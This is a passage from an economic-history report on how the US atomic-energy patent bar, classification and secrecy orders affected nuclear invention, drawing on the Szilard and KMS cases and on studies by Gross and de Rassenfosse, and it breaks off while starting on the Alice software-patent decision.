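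The hydrogen bomb is better evidence about invention itself. In 1951, five years after the bar, Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller worked out the design that made it practical while working on a government project. The United States tested a device based on that design in November 1952. This was the most important weapon invention of the period, so the central work evidently did not depend on patents, though the bar may have discouraged smaller inventions by outsiders.

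The foreign tests are even harder to interpret. Soviet scientists worked for their own government, which had no use for American patents, and spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given them information about the American design. The Soviet test shows that secrecy failed to prevent a second country from getting the bomb, but not whether the patent bar discouraged American inventors.

British scientists had taken part in the Manhattan Project, but the 1946 Act cut off most of the exchange of nuclear information between the United States and Britain. This may have delayed the British bomb. Any delay came from the controls on information and would have happened even if Congress had left patent law alone.

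### Patents as leverage

The best argument that the patent bar had an effect concerns inventors' power more than their profit. An inventor who owned a patent on an essential part of the bomb might have tried to influence what the government did with it. Szilard came closest to doing this. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* recounts that he thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later worked with Fermi on the first reactor. Wellerstein writes that Szilard tried to use his rights in the reactor inventions to gain more say in how officials ran the Manhattan Project. Groves told him to sign over the rights or leave. Szilard signed because he decided he would have even less influence outside the project.

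Szilard's contract with the United States Engineer Office (1944), dated 1 December 1943, transferred a patent application to the government for $15,417.60. That was about 16 times the $950 he earned each month as a chief physicist at the University of Chicago. His employment contract already required him to assign any inventions he made in the job. When he raised the settlement again in the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission refused to reopen it, saying that the negotiations had been long and that he had had his own lawyer.

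Groves won this dispute almost three years before Congress passed the patent bar. His power came from controlling who could work on the project and from contracts that gave the government ownership of inventions. The bar at most extended this control to people who had never signed such a contract. Under the 1910 law, even they could not have stopped the government from using a device they had patented, though they could have demanded money and perhaps attracted unwelcome publicity.

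Wellerstein similarly concludes that if the United States had recognised the French reactor applications, it would have owed the physicists royalties but could probably have used the 1946 Act to stop them from setting terms for the use of reactors. He does not think this would have been the worst outcome, though officials in 1942 could not have known how much control a patent holder would have after the war. In 1959 the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals rejected the applications because they did not teach a skilled person how to build a working reactor.

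The dispute over the plutonium patents suggests that unclear ownership caused more trouble for lawyers than for weapons builders. Glenn Seaborg's group at the University of California had done most of the basic work before signing a government contract. The inventors, the university and Bush's office all wanted the rights, and settling the dispute took about a decade. Meanwhile, Hanford used many of the disputed processes to make plutonium for the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

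Removing this kind of leverage would also be more likely to speed up weapons work than to slow it, because a patent lets its owner obstruct other people. Congress intended part of the 1946 Act to remove such obstacles by letting researchers build patented equipment for nuclear research without permission. Newman and Miller explain that the aim was to free researchers from royalties and from owners who suppressed inventions. A government that denies patents on a technology to restrain it may therefore speed it up if patent disputes were holding it back.

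### How weapon components still received patents

The word "solely" left a large gap in the bar, because most parts of a weapon have some other possible use. Wellerstein found several patents whose text describes general devices, although their drawings or history show that the inventions came from the first atomic bombs.

The government applied for a patent on Donald Hornig's "Low Impedance Switch" in November 1945, and the patent office granted it in May 1976. Hornig had designed the switch for the bomb tested in New Mexico in July 1945 and the one dropped on Nagasaki, but the patent presents it as useful wherever someone needs to close several circuits at nearly the same time. The government filed the application for Alan Ayers's "Pressure Sensitive Switch" in January 1946, and the patent office granted the patent in December 1967. That patent describes a part of the first atomic bombs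 as suitable for any airborne weapon.

Wellerstein attributes this wording to the Atomic Energy Act. The government filed both applications before Congress passed the Act, so patent lawyers must have either revised them later or written them broadly from the start for another reason. Either way, the general description allowed the patents to survive.

Such patents carried no rights over use in atomic weapons, but only the government could lawfully build those weapons, so the exclusion deprived an inventor of little beyond a possible claim for royalties. A private company could have used the same approach to patent a component for its civilian market and also sell it to the weapons programme.

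The long delays came from secrecy. Hornig waited 30 years and Ayers almost 22, because the patent office would not grant a patent until the government had declassified the application's contents. In August 1956 the Commission told Szilard that the patent office was ready to allow one of his applications, but that the patent would appear only after declassification. A patent on a process connected with uranium enrichment took even longer. The government filed the application in September 1945, renewed its secrecy order every year until 2003, and received the patent in 2004, after the inventor, James Brusie, had died.

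Wellerstein estimates that the patent office has granted at least 500 of the wartime patents. An Energy Department lawyer told him that the department pursued the old applications because taxpayers had paid for the inventions and because patents gave the inventors some recognition. Neither reason involves encouraging new weapons work. A count of nuclear patents by grant year would therefore place work done in 1945 in 1976.

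### Who controlled publication

The Atomic Energy Act gave the government a much stronger power over information than the patent bar did. Restricted Data are classified from the start, under what lawyers call the born-secret doctrine. Under the 1946 Act, even a physicist who designed a bomb alone at home would have produced classified information, unless the Commission decided it could safely be published. Congress also allowed the Commission to ask a court to stop anyone about to break the law.

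The Commission could often get its way without going to court. In 1950 it objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe had written for *Scientific American*. The magazine reluctantly changed the article and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed.

A more serious test came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used public sources and had never held a security clearance. The Energy Department, which had taken over the Commission's weapons work, argued that the article still contained Restricted Data. In March, Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary injunction against publication in *United States v. Progressive*. He held some hearings in secret. Morland and the editors did not attend these because they would have had to accept security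 clearances, and their lawyers could not tell them what had happened there.

The patent bar would not have helped the government, because Morland had not applied for a patent and did not want one. As far as private citizens were concerned, the secrecy of weapon designs depended on classification.

Classification also failed. While the case was on appeal, other people published similar information, and in September the government dropped the case as pointless. *The Progressive* printed Morland's article that November. The injunction had delayed the article by about six months and brought it far more attention than an article in a magazine with a circulation of 40,000 would normally get. Because the government withdrew, no appeals court decided whether the government may forbid people to publish a weapon design they worked out themselves.

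## What civilian nuclear research shows about private incentives

Civilian nuclear companies had more to lose from a patent bar than weapons contractors did, because they could hope to sell reactors and fuel to electric utilities at home and abroad, and a rival that copied an invention could take those customers. Congress lifted part of the bar in 1954, so researchers can check whether private work rose afterward.

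### What Congress barred in 1946 and restored in 1954

The 1946 Act barred patents on weapon inventions and on inventions useful solely in producing bomb fuel, either by enriching uranium or by making plutonium. Most American power reactors also run on enriched uranium. As with weapons, if an invention had other uses, the patent owner lost only part of the patent. In Newman and Miller's example, the owner of a patent on a high-vacuum pump could still enforce it against other industrial users, but not against uranium enrichment plants.

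Reactors for power or propulsion remained patentable, but the Atomic Energy Commission could declare such a patent "affected with the public interest". Any company the Commission had licensed to work in the field could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty. Opponents attacked this compulsory licensing more fiercely than anything else in the patent section. A former assistant patent commissioner told a House committee that the section came straight from the Soviet constitution.

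In 1954, Congress narrowed the patent bar to weapons and let inventors revive applications that the old law had blocked, but inventors could not use those applications to claim money from the government (House Committee on Government Operations, *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, 1980).

| Invention | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Useful only in an atomic weapon | No patent | No patent |
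| Useful only in enriching uranium or making plutonium | No patent | Patent, but the Commission can compel licences |
| Reactor for power or propulsion | Patent, but the Commission can compel licences | Patent, but the Commission can compel licences |
| Instrument used in nuclear research | Patent, but with no rights over that use | Patent that also covers research use |

Compulsory licensing made the restored patents less valuable than ordinary ones. Suppose a company could develop a better enrichment method for $5 million. The patent might be worth $8 million if the company could exclude its rivals, but only $4 million if it had to license them all at a royalty the Commission considered reasonable, so the 1954 reform would not have persuaded it to start. The Commission still wanted its compulsory licensing power in June 1969, when it asked Congress to extend it, according to the Joint Committee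 on Atomic Energy's *AEC Omnibus Legislation—1969* (1969).

### Why private money went into reactors and not into enrichment

Reactors were patentable under both Acts, so they can serve as a comparison group. If the patent bar had been holding back private enrichment work, that work should have grown faster than reactor work after 1954.

The opposite happened. By 1973 the United States had 29 nuclear power plants with a combined capacity of 15,000 megawatts, as reported by Abajian and Fishman, in *Supplying enriched uranium*. Enrichment was the only part of the fuel cycle still entirely in government hands. On these facts alone, restoring patents did nothing for private investment, but the two fields differed in other ways:

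| Condition for private work | Reactors | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Available before and after 1954 | Available from 1954 |
| Private ownership of plants | Allowed under licence from 1954 | Government owned every plant |
| Existing technical reports | Mostly declassified by 1955 | Still secret |
| Access to the government's secret data | Available by permit after 1954 | Closed for the main process until the early 1970s |
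| Cap on liability for accidents | From 1957 | Much less important, because the accident risk was lower |

Reactor companies gained nearly everything except a new right to patent, and their industry grew. In enrichment, companies gained the right to patent but little else, which was not enough to attract private investment while the government owned the plants and kept the technology secret. Patents might still have mattered if Congress had removed those obstacles as well.

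Congress's cap on liability may have kept companies in the reactor industry, but it can't have brought them in, because Congress did not pass it until 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) reported that nuclear power "began to take shape" in the first half of 1956, when the Commission issued basic regulations and the President approved the release of 40,000 kilograms of nuclear material for reactors at home and abroad.

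Witnesses before Congress complained more about secrecy than about patents. In 1953, when companies were pressing for access to reactor technology, the lawyer Oscar Ruebhausen testified for a committee of the New York bar that secrecy was holding back a nuclear industry. He wanted atomic information to be "born free" unless it concerned weapons or the Atomic Energy Commission could show that publishing it would do harm.

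Secrecy was still a problem after the reform. V. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1957 that "relatively few patentable ideas" seemed to have come out of classified reactor technology. He blamed both secrecy and the special patent rules. Many old reports were public by then, he said, but new reactor ideas were still classified from the start. Inventors could not easily patent them at home, or disclose them in time to secure patents abroad. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, urged Congress to lift all secrecy except on weapons. He said that people outside the Commission were afraid to publish anything unless they knew it was stale.

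Parsegian offered an impression rather than a count and was arguing for a change in the law, but he had identified a real defect in the 1954 reform. Inventors could now apply for patents on enrichment processes, but they had to wait for declassification to receive them, as with the wartime applications. The Energy Department's deputy general counsel, Eric Fygi, confirmed in 1980 that the law allowed patents on enrichment and plutonium production even when the invention contained Restricted Data. He also said that the department checked private applications for such data when deciding whether to ask for a secrecy order.

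His figures give some idea of how much private work there was. Of the 1,117 secrecy orders the department renewed in a year, 924 covered the government's own inventions, 117 came from requests by foreign governments and only 76 covered privately owned applications. Private inventors did work on sensitive nuclear technology and try to patent it, but there were few of them. The figures leave out private inventions that were never secret or that the government had already released.

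Claims for compensation were also rare. Newman and Miller had predicted that these claims would be the best evidence of whether private owners had held patents that the 1946 Act revoked. By 1980 the board that heard them had considered 40 applications of all kinds. The Act evidently took away few patents that anyone thought worth a claim. The small number of claims does not settle whether the Act discouraged research, because someone who never started a project had nothing to claim for.

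India's reform will be hard to interpret for the same reason as the American one. The Patents Act of 1970 barred patents on atomic energy inventions, while a separate law reserved nuclear power for the state. The SHANTI Act of December 2025 opened nuclear power to private companies and allowed patents on peaceful nuclear inventions, but kept sensitive work under government control. The government wanted private capital to help reach 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047. If Indian companies now invest more, the right to own and run reactors will be at least as likely a cause as the right to patent inventions. Nuclear projects also take many years, so one year is too short to judge the reform's effect.

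### The gas centrifuge

The centrifuge companies of the 1960s come closer to a test of private incentives in enrichment. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms collect near the wall, leaving more of the useful uranium-235 near the centre. The older American plants forced the gas through porous barriers, which used a lot of electricity. A centrifuge plant needed only 10% to 15% as much power and could be far smaller.

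Its small size attracted companies and alarmed the government. The National Security Archive (2012) describes a report from the period by Union Carbide, a Commission contractor, which concluded that building a small plant in secret would not be too difficult.

Several American companies began exploring the centrifuge in 1960, and the Commission decided to let them continue under security controls. It felt unable to turn them away, because private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research and the United States wanted to win the world market for nuclear technology. This account comes from Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, whose study the House Committee on Government Operations printed with its report.

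The rules took effect in April 1961. Companies with permits had to follow the Commission's security rules and give the Commission all the technical data they produced. They also had to license their inventions to the government, which would pay royalties, but they could license them to others as well. The Commission applied these terms even to companies that did not want any of its secret data. These companies could therefore keep working and might eventually earn money from patents, but they could not publish their results or choose freely whom to tell.

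By 1964 the Commission's own contractors had advanced so far beyond what Hewlett calls the "modest efforts of private industry" that its staff proposed cutting companies off from government centrifuge data. Under the proposal, companies could continue their own research but would need permission to share the results. The Commission spent five years drafting the rule but never issued it, because lawyers inside and outside the government doubted the Commission's authority to control private information.

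The industry's response to the draft shows that companies were worried about losing trade secrets. The Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the main utilities and equipment makers, complained that companies would have to hand over a large amount of proprietary information to get permission. In its members' experience, the Commission did not always keep such information from competitors. This concern fits the economic models, since a centrifuge runs inside a guarded plant where rivals cannot examine it. The next draft also promised royalties for government use of private inventions, so patents mattered to companies too.

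Private centrifuge work largely became government work. Abajian and Fishman describe the Commission's policy before the early 1970s as one of "prohibiting private industrial involvement" in enrichment. By 1973 the Commission was paying Union Carbide and the Garrett Corporation to do most of the American research, in a programme that cost about $20 million a year. Electro-Nucleonics, a New Jersey company, was developing components under another government contract.

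The Commission then reversed its policy and asked industry to build the next enrichment plants. It gave seven companies access to its secret technology, including General Electric, Westinghouse and Electro-Nucleonics. Abajian and Fishman expected enrichment to be a $5-billion-a-year business by 2000, yet no company had volunteered to build a plant. Abajian and Fishman list the obstacles as construction costs, competition from government plants, the risk of obsolescence, licensing, antitrust review and foreign rivals. They also wanted the Commission to release its cost figures so that investors could judge a project.

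Patents do not appear on the list. Their absence is only weak evidence that companies didn't care about them, because enrichment patents had been legal for 19 years and companies had little reason to complain. The list does show that a right to patent could not overcome the other obstacles. Abajian was chairman of Electro-Nucleonics, so he had an interest in emphasising the obstacles that the government could remove.

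American controls also did not stop the centrifuge from advancing abroad. In 1960 US officials tried to persuade allied governments to classify it too, and leaks from the talks helped prompt a front-page story in the *New York Times*. The National Security Archive notes that this and other press reports made the technology's potential better known around the world. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to pool their research. They expected to have three pilot plants in full operation by the autumn of 1974, probably with more than 10,000 centrifuges. European researchers had started their own programmes and did not need American companies to move there, so the American controls did not necessarily drive the work abroad.

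### KMS and laser fusion

In 1969 KMS Industries, a small private company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, began work that overlapped with the physics of the hydrogen bomb. It hoped to generate power by firing lasers at tiny pellets of heavy hydrogen, compressing each pellet until the atoms fused and released energy.

The idea came from Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, who consulted for the company. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein 2008), he recalls that he had found signs of this compression in calculations for a Commission-funded study. The Commission's director of classification advised him to apply for patents to protect his position. In 1969, its security officials told him that the work was classified and he had to stop.

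Brueckner and Keeve Siegel, who ran KMS, appealed to the commissioners and won permission to continue. The government controlled such projects through contracts that provided no money but required the company to keep its results secret. Brueckner remembered the Commission as strict but fair and thought it had delayed the work by only a few months. Wellerstein notes that letters from the time suggest a less friendly relationship, so the delay may have felt longer then than it did nearly 40 years later.

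KMS paid for the laboratory with Siegel's backing and money from Burmah Oil. It hired about 40 scientists and turned many others away. Siegel and Brueckner hoped to build and sell small fusion reactors, since early calculations suggested a few million dollars might be enough to produce one.

The company made these investments while its main invention had no patent:

| Date | What happened to the fuel pellet application |
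|---|---|
| July 1970 | Brueckner files it |
| October 1970 | The patent office imposes a secrecy order |
| October 1974 | The patent office lifts the order |
| June 1980 | The court in *In re Brueckner* rules that the weapons bar does not apply |
| October 1981 | The patent office grants the patent |

KMS raised money, built a laser and ran experiments despite four years of secrecy and a long dispute over the weapons bar. But its backers could still hope for a patent, and even one granted late would have covered reactors sold in the 1980s and 1990s. They might have refused to invest if the law had ruled out a patent from the beginning. The case is good evidence that a company can tolerate delay and secrecy when the possible market is huge, but weaker evidence about the effect of a permanent bar.

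The private effort faltered because the physics was harder than Brueckner had expected. In May 1974 KMS announced that it had produced fusion with a laser, which it called a "definitive step", as Time reported. But the pellets did not ignite as the calculations had predicted. Brueckner had thought a laser pulse of about one kilojoule might be enough, but ignition required roughly a thousand times more energy. He left that year, and believed it was practically impossible by then to find new investors. He earned nothing from the patents, which belonged to the company.

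Secrecy put KMS at a disadvantage against government laboratories. In 1972 scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California published a paper on laser compression in *Nature*. Brueckner was upset because it contained ideas that classification had kept out of his own papers. Ray Kidder, a Livermore scientist, said researchers there had been studying the subject since about 1960, so the Commission's controls had not stopped their work. Brueckner thought KMS's results had encouraged the government to do more.

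His patent applications may have helped make the field more open. Inverse reports that the applications led the government to declassify early work by John Nuckolls, the Livermore paper's lead author. Under a full bar on patents, KMS would have had less reason to file, and the government might have kept that work secret longer.

Other parts of Livermore's research stayed classified until the Energy Department decided in December 1993 to release them, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). KMS's fusion business had closed in 1990, nine years after it finally received the pellet patent. Private companies have since returned to the field. In June 2026 the department approved an early power plant design by Xcimer Energy of Denver, according to Nuclear News' *DOE approves Xcimer's laser fusion power plant design* (2026).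 Unlike KMS, Xcimer's founders could build on declassified research and on a 2022 Livermore experiment that released more fusion energy than the laser delivered to the target.

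## What secrecy orders did to invention

KMS kept investing through four years of a secrecy order, but one company pursuing an enormous market is a poor guide to how inventors usually respond. The Second World War provides a much larger sample, because the US patent office issued thousands of orders to companies and individuals, then lifted nearly all of them on one day in November 1945.

### The wartime orders and the 1945 release

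Congress revived a secrecy law from the First World War in July 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the Second World War. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, describes how officials applied it. Patent examiners forwarded any application that seemed to concern national defence, and staff from four wartime agencies reviewed it. A single recommendation was enough for a secrecy order. The applicant then received a standard letter that forbade disclosure and offered no appeal. From 1941 an inventor who disclosed the invention risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

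During World War II, the patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, compared with about one for every 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. Many wartime orders covered technologies with civilian markets. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, secrecy orders had covered 38% of those on radar and 29% of those on synthetic resins and rubber.

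On 30 August 1945, Casper Ooms, the new patent commissioner, met the agencies to plan the lifting of secrecy orders. The agencies had 90 days to list inventions that should stay secret, and the patent office cancelled the orders on all the others on 30 November. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

The mass release is useful to economists because it ended old and new orders at the same time. How long an invention stayed secret therefore depended largely on when its inventor had applied for a patent, and much less on what the invention was.

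Gross's study covers fields such as radar, chemicals and cryptography, but not the atomic bomb. Gross excluded the Manhattan Project's patents because officials had exempted them from the release. Those patents also differed from the rest in their timing. The project's lawyers filed most of them in 1945 and 1946, when the patent office was winding down its other secrecy orders, and the median wait for a patent was almost 12 years.

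### How firms responded

Gross compared firms by the share of their wartime applications in a given technology that the patent office had ordered secret. Comparing a firm's patents before and after an order would have confused the effect of the order with the end of an unusually inventive period, since a firm that receives an order has just applied for a patent and is probably in such a period. Every firm in the main comparison had patented before 1940 and received at least one order.

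The outcome was whether a firm filed any patent in the technology during a five-year period. The estimates below give the change in that probability since the early 1930s, in percentage points, for a firm with all of its wartime applications under orders compared with a firm that had almost none:

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| No wartime government research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
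| Wartime government research contract | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |

Fifteen years after the war, heavily affected firms were still less likely than other firms to patent in these technologies. The two groups had shown no clear difference in the late 1930s, so the heavily affected firms had not already been leaving these fields. The decline came mainly from firms with the highest shares of secret applications, so the effect was not necessarily proportional to the share of a firm's applications under orders.

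Some firms stopped patenting altogether. This was most common among firms whose earlier patents had all been in one technology, probably because they had the fewest other projects to turn to. Gross suggests that the shift lasted because changing the direction of research is expensive. A company that has dismissed its radio engineers and hired chemists won't necessarily switch back when a secrecy order ends.

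The lack of a clear effect on government contractors fits the nuclear record. A contractor already had a paying customer and could ask permission to share a secret invention with military suppliers. Losing a patent for a few years harmed it much less than it harmed a firm that hoped to sell to the public.

It is harder to tell whether the other firms did less research or only applied for fewer patents. A firm that never applies for a patent cannot receive a secrecy order, so a firm that has had one bad experience has good reason to avoid the patent office. Officials at the August 1945 meeting worried that a peacetime programme would lead inventors to hide their work. When the patent office asked in 2012 whether it should extend secrecy orders to economically important inventions, industry groups warned that this would either discourage research or drive it out of the patent system.

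Gross thinks research probably fell, because the effect was strongest among small firms. Earlier work on trade secret law had suggested that large firms switch more readily between patents and secrecy, so they should have reacted most if firms were only switching. But Ganglmair and Reimers found that individual inventors responded most to stronger secrecy law. If small inventors also switch readily, the pattern Gross found could as easily reflect concealment as a fall in research.

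The effect on the whole economy is also uncertain. The technologies with the highest rates of secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war. Other firms may have replaced those that left. No similar group of technologies escaped the orders, so we lack a comparison for estimating how much faster growth might have been without them.

### What stayed off the market and out of print

Secrecy orders could stop sales as well as publication, because selling a product often reveals how it works. Gross looked for evidence of this in the catalogues of Du Pont, the American chemical manufacturer with the most patents and the most secrecy orders. He identified 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945, then searched for them in five editions of the catalogue from 1938 to 1955–56.

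About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy appeared in a typical edition. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. The orders therefore seem to have delayed products without keeping them off the market permanently. Du Pont may have held back its own inventions, or other inventors may have been unable to license theirs to the company. Customers may have had another product that served the same purpose.

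Gross also tested whether the orders kept technical information from the public. The test used 1,143 word stems that were new to patent titles during the war, when "radar", "semiconductor" and "penicillin" entered the titles. Gross tracked how often these words appeared each year in the text of non-secret patents and in Google's collection of scanned books.

Until 1945, words from secret patents did not become more common relative to words from other patents. Their use then jumped in both collections and stayed higher for at least ten years. In the books, words from applications that officials had reviewed but left open showed no jump, which suggests that subject matter alone does not explain it. But the government also classified its own military research, and the end of the war loosened those controls too. The test shows that the information stayed largely out of print, but can't separate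 the patent office's contribution to the secrecy from other controls.

### The effect on later inventors

Secrecy can also reduce follow-on invention, which economists usually measure by counting how many later patents cite the original.

Officials chose important inventions for secrecy, and the patents on these inventions eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year. Comparing secret patents directly with open ones would therefore be misleading. Gross instead compared secret patents from early in the war, when an order delayed the patent by about two and a half years, with secret patents from 1945, when an order caused no clear delay. Open patents from the same fields and years served as a baseline.

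Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference came from other firms' citations, not from inventors citing their own earlier work, as one would expect if the orders had kept information from outsiders. It was concentrated in citing patents filed three or four years after the original invention and then faded. Gross describes this as a missing generation of inventions.

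Contractors' patents showed no such effect, perhaps because contractors could share their work with one another. Gross could no longer detect the effect when he combined contractors' patents with everyone else's. The citation data are also incomplete, because US patents did not list earlier patents until February 1947. Patent examiners added most citations in this period, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related but not that one inventor learned from the other.

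### Secrecy orders since 1951

The wartime law was due to expire when peace returned, which would have released the inventions still secret. Congress replaced it with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which introduced the one-year orders still used today. The new law kept the penalties but gave inventors a right of appeal.

In fiscal year 2024 the patent office imposed 356 new secrecy orders, almost three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. The Navy requested 168 of the new orders and the Air Force 113. These changes brought the latest official total to 6,471, according to figures published by FAS. *Your patent sucks*, a video discussion of secrecy orders, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal year 2025.

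Most secrecy orders cover inventions the government helped fund (FAS 2016), so the government is largely silencing its own employees and contractors. The patent office imposed an average of 15 orders a year on private inventors from 2020 to 2024, with none in 2024. A 1980 congressional report called private inventors' right to compensation "more illusory than real". In 2015, two inventors who had sued the Air Force settled for $63,000, according to a document listed on FAS's *Invention Secrecy* page.

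Nestor argued in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026) that secrecy orders on private inventors have become less effective. An inventor in the United States can disclose an invention and still apply for a patent within a year. Changes to patent law that took effect in 2013 extended this grace period to more kinds of disclosure, including use and sale abroad. They also gave inventors a reason to publish early, because an inventor's own disclosure can now stop a rival's later one from counting against the patent. Once an invention is public, a secrecy order achieves little. The director of the National Security Agency said in 1979 that an inventor who published in a journal first would not have faced such an order.

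Nestor's argument is plausible but lacks evidence that inventors of sensitive technology now publish earlier. The old law also let inventors file up to a year after publishing. Many other countries offer little or no such grace period, so a company that wants foreign patents still has a strong reason to file before it publishes.

The government also keeps its current list of technologies it reviews secret. Its 1971 list, which is public, included inflatable boats and solar generators along with chemical weapons. An inventor who doesn't know that a subject is sensitive can't avoid it. Secrecy orders therefore probably discourage mainly people who have already received one or who work close to the military.

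### Tracing inventions that never appeared

In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) studied these peacetime orders. They identified 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, whose inventors had received a secrecy order that the office later lifted. They could therefore compare secrecy with ordinary publication, whereas Gross compared longer with shorter secrecy.

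Nobody can cite an invention while it is secret. They therefore went back one step and looked at the older patents that the secret invention had cited:

- **Secret branch:** older patent A → new invention that builds on A, under a secrecy order → count later patents that cite A
- **Open branch:** similar older patent B → new invention that builds on B, published normally → count later patents that cite B

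Suppose two antenna patents from 1980 have each received three citations by 1985. That year, one engineer improves the first antenna and receives a secrecy order, while another improves the second and obtains a patent. If the first 1980 patent receives two more citations by 1990 and the second receives four, the difference may reflect inventions that the secret improvement would have inspired if it had been published.

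De Rassenfosse and colleagues matched the pairs in two stages to make them comparable. They first matched each secret invention with published ones from the same technology and year, using only patents from examiners who had also handled secret applications. They then matched the older patents by technology, year, whether the owner was American or foreign, and number of citations before the order. The main analysis covered orders lasting more than three years, because patents at the time typically took about two years to appear anyway. This left 505 older patents in the secret branch and 1,244 in the open branch.

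While the order was in force, older patents in the secret branch received about 1.35 fewer citations than similar patents in the open branch. That gap is 41% of the average for all patents in the study, or 36% of the open-branch average. A statistical model better suited to counts gave a reduction of 29%.

Later inventors had still not caught up five years after the secret invention became public. By then, the total shortfall had grown to about 2.5 citations, or 45% of the average.

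Several checks support the result:

| Check | Result during the secrecy period |
|---|---|
| Orders that lasted less than a year and so caused no real delay | No clear reduction |
| Orders that lasted more than six years | 43% fewer citations |
| Secret and open inventions that had to share at least one cited patent | 50% fewer citations |
| Later patents with similar text, whether or not they cited the older patent | About 24% fewer patents |

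The most convincing check is what happened after short orders. If the government had simply chosen inventions in declining fields, follow-on invention should have fallen after those orders too.

### Whether inventors stopped inventing or stopped filing

Fewer later patents could still mean that companies had moved their work into secrecy. Defence contractors would be the most likely to do this because they know which subjects attract secrecy orders. De Rassenfosse and colleagues therefore separated citations by firms with Defense Department research contracts from citations by everyone else.

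Citations by contractors fell by 0.6, about 27% of their average, while citations by other organisations fell by 0.9, about 72% of a much lower average. Citations also fell in technologies where nobody had received an order, and excluding every firm that had ever received one made little difference. If firms had merely been avoiding the patent office, the fall should have been steepest among contractors, so the paper concludes that follow-on invention itself declined.

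The evidence for this is stronger than Gross's evidence that firms did less research, but it is still indirect. A company with no defence contracts may keep its work secret for commercial reasons, and the study could not cover inventions that nobody tried to patent. Some follow-on inventions may also have been missing because they were under secrecy orders too.

The sample also excludes inventions that never became patents, and there may be many of them. *Invention Secrecy Hits Recent High* (Aftergood, 2018) reports that the patent office lifted 77 secrecy orders in 2018 but said it had no record of patents on any of the inventions released that year. The most sensitive inventions may also be missing from the sample because they are still secret.

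The fall in later work under secrecy varied with distance. De Rassenfosse and colleagues found a large fall in citations from organisations more than 500 kilometres from the older patent's owner, but no clear fall from those within 100 kilometres. People nearby often know one another and work on similar problems, so they may depend less on published documents. Studies of faster patent publication also suggest that inventors learn from patents. However, a secrecy order also blocks conference talks and sales brochures, and De Rassenfosse and colleagues could not separate the effect of these restrictions from that of the missing patent.

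### How much of this a patent bar would repeat

Unlike a patent bar, a strict secrecy order can stop an inventor from selling or discussing the product. The $10 million project in the earlier example was still worth $18 million as a trade secret, so a bar would lead the inventor to pursue it in secret. But if the inventor expected an order that prevented any sale, the trade secret would be worth almost nothing, and only generous compensation would justify starting.

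Secrecy orders vary widely in how much they restrict. About 41% of the new orders in 2024 were of the mildest type, which FAS describes as restricting exports while allowing other disclosure for legitimate business. Such an order may do little harm to a company whose customers are all American. The wartime orders were much harsher, so Gross's estimates probably overstate how far a patent bar would drive firms away from a field.

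However, a bar on patenting is permanent, whereas an inventor under a secrecy order can usually still hope for a patent. A delay of two or three years matters little to a company that expects to start selling in ten years, but losing the patent could end the project. For technologies that are slow to develop, such as fusion power, a bar could therefore discourage more research than a typical secrecy order does.

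The 41% fall in follow-on invention more clearly overstates the effect of a patent bar, because some inventors would publish without a patent. If a bar led inventors to hide 60% of the inventions they would otherwise have patented and publish the rest, follow-on invention would fall by about 25%, assuming each hidden invention reduced later work as much as a secrecy order does. The fall could be smaller still, because a company that chooses secrecy can usually sell its product, and buyers may work out how it was made.

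Secrecy would then suppress the technology as well as conceal it. The original inventor would carry on in secret, but other people would do less because they had nothing to build on. How much less they would do depends on how many inventors turn to secrecy when they are denied patents but have no legal duty to stay silent.

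## What firms did when whole fields lost patent protection

A secrecy order denies an inventor both a patent and the freedom to publish, which makes it hard to tell how much each loss matters. The closest modern equivalent to a patent bar with no other controls is the US Supreme Court's June 2014 decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*. After the decision, companies in much of the software industry often could no longer patent their software, but they could still write, sell, publish or hide it as they liked.

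### How *Alice* removed software patents

Alice Corporation owned patents on a computerised scheme for settling financial trades through an intermediary. The court held that carrying out a known idea on a computer does not make it patentable. Under the court's test, which examiners and judges apply, a patent claim that involves an abstract idea is eligible only if something else in the claim turns the idea into an inventive concept (Kesan and Wang, 2020, *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office*). Courts have since applied the same test to machine learning.

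Companies could not easily prepare for the Supreme Court's ruling in Alice because its outcome was hard to predict. The ten appeals court judges had split five to five on Alice's claims to computer systems. Seven had rejected its claims to methods, but for different reasons.

*Alice* still blocked patents less completely than the nuclear bar did. The court never defined "abstract", so many software inventions remained patentable and applicants had to guess which ones. The ruling also weakened patents that companies already held, since a court could now strike them down. Software companies kept their copyright, which stops a rival from copying code but not from writing a different program that does the same job.

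The effect on applications varied a great deal between fields, according to figures from Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues (2022), in *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition*:

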